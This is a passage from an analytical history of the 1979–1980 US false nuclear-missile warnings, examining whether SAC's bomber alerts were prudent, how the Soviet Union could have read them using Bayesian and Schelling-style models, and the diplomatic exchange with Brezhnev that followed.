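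An officer can also wait for confirmation, but waiting becomes riskier within minutes. Taking ten seconds to check a second display loses almost nothing, but waiting five minutes for radars to detect a submarine-launched missile may mean losing the bombers.

### How often was a warning true?

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 Missile Display Conferences about possible threats to North America and four Threat Assessment Conferences that officers held between January 1979 and June 1980, none of which involved an actual attack.

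Officers regularly had to assess launches of real missiles. Brown told Carter that the Soviet Union test-launched about 50 to 60 missiles a year. Officers quickly dismissed most of these launches, generally because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction.

Earlier figures are much lower, most likely because officials counted only the more serious cases. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. In every case, NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence that the warning was real. Odom wrote in October 1979 that the White House switchboard alerted him two or three times a year. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that failing computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year. This was only an impression, because nobody had kept records of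 such failures before June 1980.

Because the record contains no attacks, the counts can give the chance that a particular warning is true only if they are combined with a guess about the chance of war. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the risk of a surprise Soviet attack was 1 in 1,000 a year and that any attack would have led to both kinds of conference. At the rate conferences were held in 1979 and early 1980, about 1 in 100,000 display conferences on possible threats and about 1 in 2,700 Threat Assessment Conferences would have been responses to a real attack.

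If a precaution carried no risk of provocation, an average display conference would be right at the threshold for acting, and a Threat Assessment Conference would be well above it. If that risk were 1 in 1,000, neither would come close to justifying a precaution. A Threat Assessment Conference would justify one only if the risk were below about 1 in 55,000. People could reasonably believe the true risk is higher or lower than this, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same alert.

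A political crisis could strengthen or weaken the case for acting before a warning is confirmed. The warning is more likely to be true when the two countries are already close to fighting, but the adversary is also watching more closely and has more reason to mistake a precaution for an attack.

### Was the bomber alert prudent?

Hart and Goldwater called sending the crews to their aircraft "a prudent step" and said it was right to do so very early, because the bombers would have only a few minutes to escape. They also rejected any suggestion that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war. The equipment had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and had done nothing irreversible.

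The senators also worried about the opposite mistake, reacting too slowly to a real attack. There had been "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers realized that the data were wrong, and the senators asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data. An officer who waits for clean, consistent information might act too late.

The Pentagon prepared an even calmer summary for the chairmen of the two armed services committees, which could double as a press release if the incident leaked. The summary, attached to *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), described the aircraft movements as a precaution under standard procedures, with "no change in overall US defense posture". In private, Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious" and that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

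The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was less reassured. It reported in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Its head, Charles Bowsher, went further in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985). He told a House subcommittee that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had not stopped.

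It is unclear what Bowsher meant by this. The record doesn't support him if he meant retaliation, because nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference and the bombers never left their parking places. If he meant precautions, the forces actually took them. He may have been thinking of a mass bomber take-off, which was only a few steps away on 3 June. The General Accounting Office was also pressing the Pentagon to fix NORAD's computers, and had little reason to play down the consequences of their failures.

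Later writers have disagreed about whether such incidents were near misses. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He thought the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful. A 2014 report by Chatham House, a London research institute, described a series of "disturbing close calls". Kimball called the alarm of November 1979 one of the most dangerous of the nuclear age.

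In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Peter Huessy, a consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, calls talk of a near miss "greatly exaggerated". He was replying to the former defense secretary William Perry, who led the Pentagon's review of the warning system after the June alarms and cites the false alarms as a reason to abolish land-based missiles. Huessy relies on Hart and Goldwater's finding that no one had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference. He also writes that no "threat conference" ever took place, which is wrong if he means the Threat Assessment Conferences that the senators listed.

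Huessy is right that the United States did not come close to launching its missiles, but the precautions could still have been dangerous because the Soviet Union might have reacted to the bombers. This risk is consistent with every fact in Senators Hart and Goldwater's published report, which does not discuss it. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* (1981) warned that "mistaken preparations" could cause a real Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked a US defence official whether an alert might start a "chain reaction" among Soviet duty officers. He would not rule it out, and said he hoped that the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

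Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarizes, adds that the good outcome in 1980 is weak evidence of what might have happened under worse conditions. If the false data had arrived during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, officials might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. This is a fair objection to treating the two June alerts as proof that the procedures worked. Two uneventful alerts are also far too few to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

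The senators were right about the principle, but SAC could have followed it with fewer needless alerts. Within seconds, its controller could have checked NORAD's figures against the direct sensor display, which showed no missiles. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to make that comparison first under most conditions, which suggests that its commanders also thought there was time for it.

This check was also imperfect because, according to Bowsher, NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently and could produce different assessments from the same information. An officer could therefore see conflicting displays during a real attack. The Air Force recognized the problem in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences by 1985.

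### How precautions can reduce the pressure to launch missiles

Launching missiles on warning is another way to keep an enemy from destroying them on the ground, but it requires much better evidence. Launching on a false warning starts a war almost by definition, so *r* is close to 1. With the same illustrative values as before, the rule would require commanders to be about 95 percent sure that the attack was real. Wohlstetter likewise wrote in 1958 that a decision to fire missiles must wait for much clearer evidence than a decision to send up bombers.

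Early precautions can make it easier to wait for confirmation. If the bombers and the command aircraft will survive, as well as the submarines at sea, the president can still retaliate after the first warheads land and has less reason to act on a report that may be false. The command aircraft may matter more than the bombers, because surviving weapons are little use if no one can send them an order.

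People who disagree about much else accept this reasoning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and a leading critic of launch on warning, called in *Loose Cannons* (2020) for a "robust and enduring" command system so that the United States could rely on retaliating after an attack. Huessy, who disputes Blair's account of the dangers of land-based missiles, also writes that "the inevitability of a response is far more important than its immediacy".

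Precautions cannot remove all of the pressure, because getting bombers into the air does not protect the missiles in their silos, and a president who waits may lose most of the land-based force. Brown had thought since at least 1970 that the possibility of a launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". As secretary of defense, he supported adding launch under attack to the war plan. A Pentagon review whose recommendations he began to implement described the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

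In a June 1978 Pentagon study, reproduced in the National Security Archive's 2019 collection, his own analysts agreed that the option might deter an attack by leaving Soviet leaders uncertain. But they did not think the United States could depend on launching in time. They wrote that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do ...".

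Odom wanted to drop the option of launching from under attack. He had offered his account of the false warning of 3 October 1979 as background for a second memorandum, *Launch From Under Attack* (White House, 1979), which he sent to Brzezinski five days later. He objected first that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He was more troubled by the high probability that the Soviets would attack and disable the warning system itself.

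He also doubted that the launch would achieve much beyond provoking a major Soviet response, because the plan aimed the missiles at some conventional military targets and at Soviet silos that would already be empty. If the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the first American warheads could destroy many of those arriving later, a problem known as fratricide. If the option leaked, it would contradict the official policy of controlling escalation and look like an admission of strategic inferiority.

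Odom asked Brzezinski to press Brown to withdraw the option, but the National Security Archive thinks his memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. The false warning of November 1979 soon supported part of Odom's case. However, officers rejected the warning by checking the sensors, so the system was better at identifying a false alarm than Odom's criticism implied. The episode did not resolve his worry about a real attack that began by destroying the sensors.

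A Pentagon report from mid-1981 described a scenario in which only three and a half minutes would pass between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the attack on American command and communications. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The report put the chance of an assured launch under attack as "extremely low", even with US forces already on high alert. With so little time, a command aircraft that waited for confirmation might never take off.

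Under Ronald Reagan's 1981 nuclear policy directive, the United States would not rely on launching its missiles on warning in an "irrevocable manner", though it would leave the Soviets unsure of how it might respond. But it "must be prepared to launch our recallable bomber forces" on warning that a Soviet nuclear attack had begun. The directive made it safer for a president to hold back missiles by committing the United States to a larger and more visible movement of bombers.

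## How can a defensive precaution look like preparation for attack?

Bomber crews run to their aircraft, start the engines and get ready to take off whether they are trying to escape a missile or have been sent to start a war. An adversary may detect this activity but cannot see the warning display that prompted it. If the warning is false, the adversary knows that it has not attacked anyone, so the real reason for the activity is hard to guess.

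If Soviet intelligence had noticed SAC aircraft starting their engines at bases across the United States on 3 June 1980, Soviet leaders might have attributed it to an exercise or a technical fault, or they might have suspected a surprise attack. If they suspected an attack, they would have had the same reason as SAC's controller to protect their forces before they were sure. American sensors could then have detected the Soviet precautions, which would have made the original false warning seem more credible. This would be mutual alerting, in which one side's alert prompts the other's, which then seems to justify the first.

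### Why escape and attack start alike

The economist and nuclear deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling thought Europe had faced the same problem in 1914. In *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it...* (2026), he wrote that a country preparing for war had to do the same things as one about to start it, so an enemy could not tell them apart. Railways could take an army to the border in a few days, either to attack or to defend. Full mobilization might have been a prudent precaution for Russia, but it would have threatened Germany and might have provoked it to mobilize too.

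Schelling saw a similar difficulty with bombers. Bombers that take off on a warning should at first fly towards their targets, because circling near home would waste fuel if the war turned out to be real. If their commanders recall them, they land short of fuel, with tired crews, and are easier to destroy than before they left. An adversary who understands this may expect the other side to attack while its bombers are still ready. Starting engines on the ground has the same drawback to a much smaller degree.

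Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. How serious this is depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, and partly on whether other states can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. If they can, Jervis thought, the problem almost disappears, because a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

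Jervis counted warning systems and hardened missile silos as purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier. He considered weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive. A bomber on alert is harder to classify, because the quick start that lets it escape an attack would also help it to attack without warning. Jervis quoted the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at".

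Jervis was writing mainly about armaments, which take years to build. Governments have time to study a new fleet and argue about its purpose, but they might have only minutes to interpret an alert.

### What could the other side detect?

Each precaution leaves different traces. The times below are rough inferences from how the traces would reach an observer, not measurements of Soviet intelligence.

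| Precaution | What an observer might notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering crews to their aircraft | A burst of radio messages, even in an unreadable code | Within minutes, with a receiver in range |
| Starting engines | Noise, exhaust heat and activity around the aircraft | Within minutes near the base; otherwise, when a suitable satellite passes |
| Taking off | Aircraft radio and radar transmissions | Within minutes by interception; hours before bombers from the United States reach Soviet radar |
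| Moving bombers to other airfields | Unusual flights and radio traffic, then aircraft parked in new places | Minutes to hours |
| Grounding civil aircraft | Cancelled flights and instructions to pilots on open channels | Within minutes, by anyone listening |
| Moving people into shelters | Sirens, broadcasts and emptying streets | Within minutes |

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained that grounding civil aircraft leaves fewer planes in the sky, which makes enemy bombers easier to recognize and the warning system more reliable. He also observed that the armed forces would already take any precaution that was easy to sustain every day. The ones left for an emergency are those that a country cannot keep up for long, such as grounding airliners or putting everyone on 24-hour duty. These measures stand out because they are rare.

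*Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, which Bracken adapted from his 1983 book on nuclear command, contains the best evidence that an adversary can detect an alert quickly. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. SAC raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields. According to Bracken, Soviet electronic reconnaissance satellites or "other technical means" apparently detected this almost immediately, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

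Moving bombers to new airfields produces more detectable signs, over a longer period, than starting their engines and shutting them down a few minutes later. Bracken says about a hundred B-52s were readied in June 1980, a figure that does not appear in the official accounts. Even if he is right, the engine starts might have gone unnoticed unless someone was listening for the order or watching a base.

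### How much should an engine start change an observer's mind?

A Soviet analyst who did detect the engine start would have to consider how often it happens when no attack is coming. Let *q* be the chance of an attack as the analyst saw it beforehand, *a* the chance of a force-wide engine start if an attack is coming, and *f* the chance of one if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after the observation is

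*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the analyst thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack in a given period, that nine in ten attacks would begin with a force-wide engine start, and that such starts also occur in 1 of every 1,000 peaceful periods. Out of 100 million periods, about 1,000 would lead to an attack, and 900 of those would include an engine start. About 100,000 peaceful periods would also include one. After seeing an engine start, the analyst should therefore put the chance of attack at 900 in 100,900, or about 1 percent.

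If peaceful starts are 100 times rarer, only about 1,000 peaceful periods include one, and the chance of attack rises to about 47 percent, even though the bombers have done the same thing in both cases.

| Chance of attack before the observation | Peaceful periods with a force-wide start | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 47% |
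| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 1 in 1,000 | about 90% |
| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 1 in 10 | about 8% |

If the analyst already puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 during a crisis, even the more common kind of start raises it to about 90 percent, assuming such starts are as rare as in peacetime. But a frightened government is more likely to take precautions in a crisis, whether or not it means to attack. If a force-wide start occurs in one in ten crisis periods that do not lead to an attack, the chance of attack after such a start is only about 8 percent.

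The assumption that nine attacks in ten would begin with a visible engine start may also be an overestimate, because an attacker who wants surprise has good reason to avoid one. If only one attack in ten began this way, the 90 percent in the crisis example would fall to about 50 percent.

Analysts can also err by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose they also see a command aircraft take off, which happens before 9 in 10 attacks but in only 1 in 100 peaceful periods. If the take-off and the engine start are independent, the chance of attack in the first row rises from about 1 percent to about 45 percent. But if every false warning that starts the bombers also launches the aircraft, the take-off adds no information and the chance stays at about 1 percent. A single fault can cause both, as in June 1980, when a faulty circuit set bombers and command aircraft in motion.

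Bracken describes American officers facing a similar problem in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In one night they received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet heading out of the Black Sea. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The reports were unrelated, but because they arrived together, they looked like parts of one operation. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

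### When would suspicion lead to a strike?

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. He compared them to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, each holding a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, or that the other expects him to.

His basic model gives peace a value of 1 for each side, and a war that both start at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Suppose the Soviet Union puts the chance of an American attack at *P*. Striking first is worth 0.5(1 − *P*), because it gains from surprise only if the Americans are not attacking too. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*. Striking is better when *P* is above 50 percent. More generally, if a successful surprise is worth *h* to the attacker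 and −*h* to the victim, the threshold is 1 − *h*.

With these values, the 1 percent suspicion in the first row of the table is far below the threshold for a strike, 47 percent is just below it and 90 percent is well above it. The threshold would be higher for leaders who thought any nuclear war, even one they started with a surprise attack, was nearly as bad as being attacked.

Schelling's result was less alarming than his burglar story suggests. If both sides can see the basic risk that each will attack, and it is below the threshold for striking first, neither has a reason to strike. Each knows this about the other, so thinking about what the other side thinks does not add to the fear. If either side already has enough reason to attack, both will.

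But this reassurance depends on both sides seeing the same risks. On 3 June 1980, SAC's controller saw a warning of missiles that did not exist, and the Soviets could not have known what he saw or how seriously his superiors took it.

Schelling also found ways for fear to build up. A nervous burglar may become more likely to fire by accident, which makes the householder more nervous, and so on. Fear can also build through warning systems, because officers determined never to miss an attacking plane will more often mistake a seagull for one. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely may accept weaker evidence before retaliating, which raises its own chance of attacking by mistake. The other side can see this increased danger and accept weaker evidence too.

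Whether this process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose the chance of a mistaken American attack rises by 1 percentage point, and each side responds to any increase on the other side with an increase half as large. The total American increase eventually levels off at about 1.3 points. If each response is nine-tenths as large, it levels off at about 5.3 points. If each side fully matches the other, it never levels off. These rates are invented, but the pattern follows from Schelling's equations.

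A precaution could start the same escalation as a mistaken attack. If one side starts engines as a precaution, the other may respond by accepting weaker evidence of a launch, and that change would be much harder to observe than the running engines.

### Two warning systems watching each other

Bracken thought modern warning systems had made this kind of interaction faster and harder to control. He wrote that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system", because each side's commanders quickly learned of the other's alerts through their sensors. Each side also monitored the other's warning and intelligence systems. One side's precautions could look like a threat to the other, whose response would raise the alert level further.

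He thought a single failure was unlikely to cause a war in peacetime because there were too many checks, which he believed had made such a war less likely than 25 years earlier. But he worried that a high alert deliberately removes some of those checks so that forces can act quickly, just as headquarters are receiving a flood of new information. He argued that mobilization in 1914 moved Europe step by step towards war, with no way to turn back. He could imagine a modern alert escalating until one side moved nuclear warheads out of storage, attacked submarines near its coast or disabled satellites.

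The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 support only part of this theory. They show that an error in Colorado could quickly set American aircraft moving at bases thousands of miles away, but not that the movement would have spread to Soviet forces. For that, Bracken relies mainly on the 1978 episode and on how the sensors were designed. He also says that American missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher alert in November 1979, which conflicts with Harold Brown's report to President Carter.

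According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett quotes in a paper for *Science & Global Security*, NORAD gave equal weight to satellite sensors, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. This suggests a more specific way for the two systems to mislead each other, since a crisis could supply the intelligence indication and a single false sensor reading could supply the second.

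This standard is weaker than the policy of requiring detections from two different kinds of sensor. If a Soviet alert counted as strategic intelligence, an American precaution could help confirm the false warning that had caused it. For example, if one sensor falsely detected a missile and American bomber crews started their engines, Soviet forces might go on alert in response, and NORAD could count that alert as its second indication. The June 1980 fault would not have met even this standard, because NORAD's own sensors showed nothing. The radar report of October 1979 could have supplied the first indication.

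The other side would not have had much time to mistake a precautionary alert for preparation to attack on a quiet night. That mistake is more plausible in a crisis, when the other side's forces may already be on alert. Blair (1993) argued in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that people had generally underestimated the danger of unintended escalation in a crisis. Both sides' command systems were vulnerable to attack, and both sides had come to depend on launching after an uncertain warning.

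### Why an accidental signal is hard to take back

Governments sometimes want an adversary to notice an alert. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can show that they are serious. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they abandoned it. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. A leader who did not care much about the dispute would be less willing to do either.

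The political scientist Slantchev argues that mobilization sends two kinds of signal at once, because a government pays for it whatever happens and it also makes backing down more costly. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested these two kinds of signal and two others in experiments, and found that each could make a message more credible when its cost was high. Schelling had made a similar point about bombers, writing that if they take off noisily but at little cost or risk, they "may demonstrate little".

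Starting bombers' engines is an easy precaution, so it does little to show resolve. It can still alarm an observer who fears a surprise attack, because an attacker would also have to start the engines before the bombers could leave.

The United States intended the Soviets to see its bomber movements in April 1978. In Bracken's words, the Americans wanted to "let the Soviets know that we know" how close the submarines had come. Soviet commanders knew where they had sent their submarines, so they could work out what had caused the alert and how to end it. They could not have done so in June 1980, because the cause was a faulty circuit that they didn't know about and couldn't repair.

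The United States would also have had difficulty explaining its precautions. The officers who ordered them were trying to find out whether missiles were coming, and might not have known that anyone had noticed the engines. Schelling wrote that governments are reluctant to tell an enemy that they are at all prone to false alarms. Even a prompt and honest explanation might not have been believed, because a government planning a surprise attack could also claim a computer error.

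For this reason, he thought telling the truth was usually not enough. A state would also have to offer evidence that its forces were not in a position to exploit the other side's trust. He discussed a scenario that the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had described at a press conference. In it, meteors or electronic interference cause a false warning on Soviet radar, and Soviet bombers set off for the United States while American bombers are also in the air. The two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, and each side draws the "natural conclusion" that the other is attacking.

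To stop them, the governments would have to agree on a withdrawal that gave neither an advantage, and each would have to see that the other was complying. Schelling thought the governments would have hours at best to do this, and possibly no time at all.

Reassuring the other side can also undo the precaution. SAC could have shut off its bombers' engines to show that they were not about to attack, but that would have made them easier to destroy if the warning had been real. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues more generally that states can rarely reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves. They can do so safely only when offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

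### How serious is the danger?

Brown had good reason to think that an engine start would not alarm the Soviets, because SAC's crews often practised it. If one peaceful period in ten includes a force-wide start, then in the calm-period example, seeing one would raise the Soviets' estimate of the chance of attack only to about 1 in 11,000. Such practice makes an alert much less informative, as SAC would want if the Soviets were watching.

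But the relevant figure is how often the whole force starts its engines together. If most practices involve one base at a time, a hundred bombers starting at 2:30 in the morning may still look unusual. Routine exercises can also hide preparations for a real attack, so they may not reassure a suspicious observer. In a crisis, even a common signal can be worrying (see the last row of the table).

The June 1980 alerts were also short, and SAC crews ran their engines for only part of them. Soviet observers would have had to detect the activity, report it and persuade a commander to act before it ended. According to the National Security Archive, it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected even the November 1979 alert before American newspapers reported it. But a short alert is reassuring only if the observer sees it end. A satellite might pass over as the crews start their engines and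 be out of range when they shut them down.

The strongest argument against an immediate Soviet strike is that it would have gained less once the bombers were ready to escape. In Schelling's model, a side that fears an attack may become less inclined to strike if the enemy has also become harder to surprise. With the values used earlier, a strike that cannot surprise the enemy is worth 0 instead of 0.5, which raises the threshold for striking from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

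The threshold for striking first does not rise further because the side deciding whether to strike can still lose its own forces by waiting. At a 90 percent chance of attack, it would still strike. If its forces were equally safe, it would do better to wait unless an attack were certain. American precautions can therefore make an attack on American bombers less attractive, but they cannot remove Soviet fears of losing their own missiles and bombers.

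Schelling thought that if both sides had forces that could survive an attack, they could follow the rule "When in doubt, wait". Jervis likewise wrote that states need not respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger if a surprise attack cannot destroy them. Having more missiles also helps a force survive. In one of Schelling's examples, a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave the country with too few, an enemy needs slightly more than 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800.

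Cimbala, writing in the Naval War College Review, thinks the superpowers' very large arsenals in 1980 protected them so well against a first strike that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. Blair was less reassured, and in *Mad Fiction* (2014) he described the idea of stable deterrence, based on survivable forces under leaders' firm control, as the official story "for public consumption". His earlier work on vulnerable command systems explains the objection. A Soviet leader who worried about losing the means of command might therefore feel pressure to act early, even with thousands of warheads in reserve.

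## How did the Soviet Union react to the American alerts?

Soviet leaders reacted with protests, press commentary and questions from diplomats. There is no known evidence that they also raised the readiness of their own forces. They responded only after American newspapers had reported the alarms, so their complaints are little evidence of what Soviet officers noticed while American aircraft were moving.

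### Brezhnev's message

Four days after the alarm of 9 November 1979, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Secretary of State Vance and gave him an oral message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to President Carter. Vance (1979) reported the visit to Carter that evening, so his date of 13 November is better than the National Security Archive's date of 14 November, when the State Department cabled the text to its embassy in Moscow.

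Brezhnev said he had received reports that American equipment had signalled a nuclear missile attack and that "appropriate means" had gone on alert in response. He said any responsible leader would feel "extreme anxiety" about this, and asked what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents. He was also troubled by reports that nobody had told President Carter, his secretary of defense or any other responsible official, which meant the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" without the president knowing. He said such errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent", and added that the Americans were blaming a computer even though people had made the decisions.

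Much of this was accurate. Fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, and Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had informed Carter or the secretary of defense. The New York Times had reported that the warning was not considered urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive thinks the newspaper was misled, because it dates Brzezinski's night-time phone call to this alarm. If the call came in June 1980, as seems likely, the Times was close to the truth. Brezhnev exaggerated when he spoke of a precipice, since officers had quickly judged the warning false.

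Vance promised to answer Dobrynin later. As the ambassador left, George Vest, the assistant secretary for European affairs, told him that the Americans were still reviewing the incident but had several mechanisms to keep their forces from being deployed by mistake. However, ten fighters, none carrying nuclear weapons, had just been deployed by mistake.

### Propaganda or genuine concern?

On 15 November the Soviet news agency TASS published comments on the alarm. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that they followed the same line as Brezhnev's private message. Odom had suspected from the message's tone that it was "not a serious communication", and now called it the "opening shot in a propaganda campaign". He thought the Soviets wanted to exploit what they believed they knew about Carter's attitude to nuclear weapons.

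Odom was worried because NATO ministers were due to decide in Brussels on 12 December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. He expected Soviet operatives to try to get anti-nuclear groups "into the streets" over the false alarm, and feared public pressure for a major investigation would grow in the United States and Europe. He wanted a sharp reply so that Washington would not be "in second place throughout this exchange".

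Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed. In a memorandum of 16 November (State Department, 1979), he wrote that it was "not very sensible" to look for hidden political purposes in the Soviet complaint. He asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned to learn that a similar false alert in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air. He also pointed out that such alerts were not rare, and was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them.

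Odom had good grounds for suspicion. The Soviet government cared a great deal about the missile decision, and NATO (1980) recorded a "strong reaction from Moscow" afterwards, including a refusal to negotiate on the alliance's terms. Brezhnev also proposed nothing that might have made the next false alarm less dangerous, such as a promise by each side to notify the other. He asked only what mechanism could allow such an incident, which was closer to an accusation than a request for information.

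But the Soviets had not chosen the timing of the alarm, and TASS could have exploited it without a message to Carter. Brezhnev complained through a confidential channel, where he could not influence European voters. Soviet diplomats also raised the subject again in private after NATO had made its decision, when it was too late to prevent it. As late as 28 November, the State Department was still saying that the Soviets might bring up the incident in public again.

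Odom himself had told Brzezinski five weeks before the message that the warning system was not good enough to support a decision to launch missiles, so he presumably understood that a Soviet leader had reason to worry about it. Brezhnev was most likely concerned and also saw a chance to embarrass Washington. Shulman was right that the concern deserved an answer, whatever Brezhnev's other motives.

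Brezhnev demanded perfection, although Soviet warning systems had also produced false alarms. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a very similar mistake in January 1978. During a senior party official's visit to an early-warning radar in the Far East, the unit's commander ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The simulated missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. Officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979, operators used the path of an American missile for calibration, and the system treated it as real.

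It is unclear whether Brezhnev knew about either case. The cases might have made Soviet officers more inclined to believe that test data could get into a live American display. The officers would also have known how far such an error could spread before anyone stopped it.

### An insulting answer

American officials took three weeks to reply, mostly because they could not agree on the tone. Shulman at first opposed sending any answer, seeing no reason to "overload the circuits with another protest now". Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin of Odom's memorandum, apparently beside this argument. But according to the National Security Archive, Brzezinski and the Defense Department then took control of the reply. Robert Komer and his staff at the Pentagon thought a version by Gates was much too soft and tried to toughen it.

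The Pentagon's draft of 16 November, which became the basis of the final text, called Brezhnev's assertions "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. It added that complaining about the incident did not "serve the purposes of peace or strategic stability". Senior State Department officials also disliked Brezhnev's tone, but wanted time to consider the merits of his case. They thought a cavalier answer might unsettle the allies, who were already arguing about the new missiles.

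Shulman considered the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff". He drafted an alternative in which Carter would call the Soviet concern understandable, say that press accounts were incomplete and therefore misleading, and agree that there should be no errors in such matters. Even this version did not explain which aircraft had taken off or why, which Soviet officers would have needed to know to interpret a similar movement in future.

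Carter had meanwhile received a much franker account from Harold Brown, in a report that Odom forwarded on 21 November. Brown wrote that questions in the United States and abroad about the alarm reflected "understandable concern". He admitted mistakes and said the incident "causes me real concern", but found it reassuring overall because people had caught the error before it could cascade. The United States could have included some of this in a reply to Moscow without revealing secrets.

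Vance approved the sharper version by accident, according to the Archive. He reportedly disliked it but did not want to reopen the argument. His advisers thought it was inappropriate for a message between two heads of state, so they arranged for a more junior official to deliver it. On 4 December Robert Barry, of the State Department's European bureau, gave it to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a minister-counsellor at the Soviet embassy.

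Later that month, the Soviet chargé d'affaires delivered a reply as a "non-paper", a diplomatic note without official status. The State Department cabled it to Moscow on 19 December. The Soviets said that the American answer was not "satisfactory" and that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern", not to engage in polemics. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within days, and relations became much worse.

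### What did the NATO allies hear?

European governments had started asking questions before they knew about Brezhnev's message. The Dutch defence ministry expected a question in parliament on 15 November, so it urgently asked the Pentagon for information and received it on 14 November. A member of the Danish parliament had also asked about the alarm by 21 November. These questions support Odom's view that the incident could affect the missile decision. However, the Dutch request came before the TASS commentary, so American news reports were enough to cause it.

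*TNF* (1979), a State Department cable of 28 November on the planned theatre nuclear forces, told American diplomats to stress the safeguards against hasty action when briefing allies. They were also to warn that the Soviets seemed to be "taking advantage of any situation" to weaken support for the deployment. Odom's interpretation had become the official line, at least for conversations with allies.

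The most disputed part of the cable concerns the fighters. Diplomats were to say that a small number of air defence aircraft had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". Sagan read this as a reference to an earlier, separate alert that never happened.

The wording allows a less damaging interpretation. According to the sentence before it, all commands had confirmed the data as false in less than six minutes, so "that time" could be the moment of confirmation, and the alert "prior to" it could be the false alarm itself. The cable would then be accurate, though badly written. Sagan's objection still matters because an ambassador who heard the sentence read aloud could easily have concluded that the fighters had nothing to do with the computer error.

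The cable also did not mention that the president's airborne command post had taken off, which might have worried the allies more than a few fighters. It described every command's conduct as "entirely proper", although Carter's staff had received Brown's admission of mistakes a week earlier. If Brown's report was correct, the diplomats could truthfully say that no strategic nuclear unit had moved towards a higher alert, which was probably what the allies cared about most.

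### June 1980: fewer words, the same worry

When false missile warnings recurred in June 1980, Brown wanted to keep the matter quiet. In a 7 June memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense promised to be "brutally honest internally" but to pursue repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Brown wrote that command and control was an essential part of deterrence, and he wanted to avoid incidents that weakened American confidence in it or changed Soviet perceptions.

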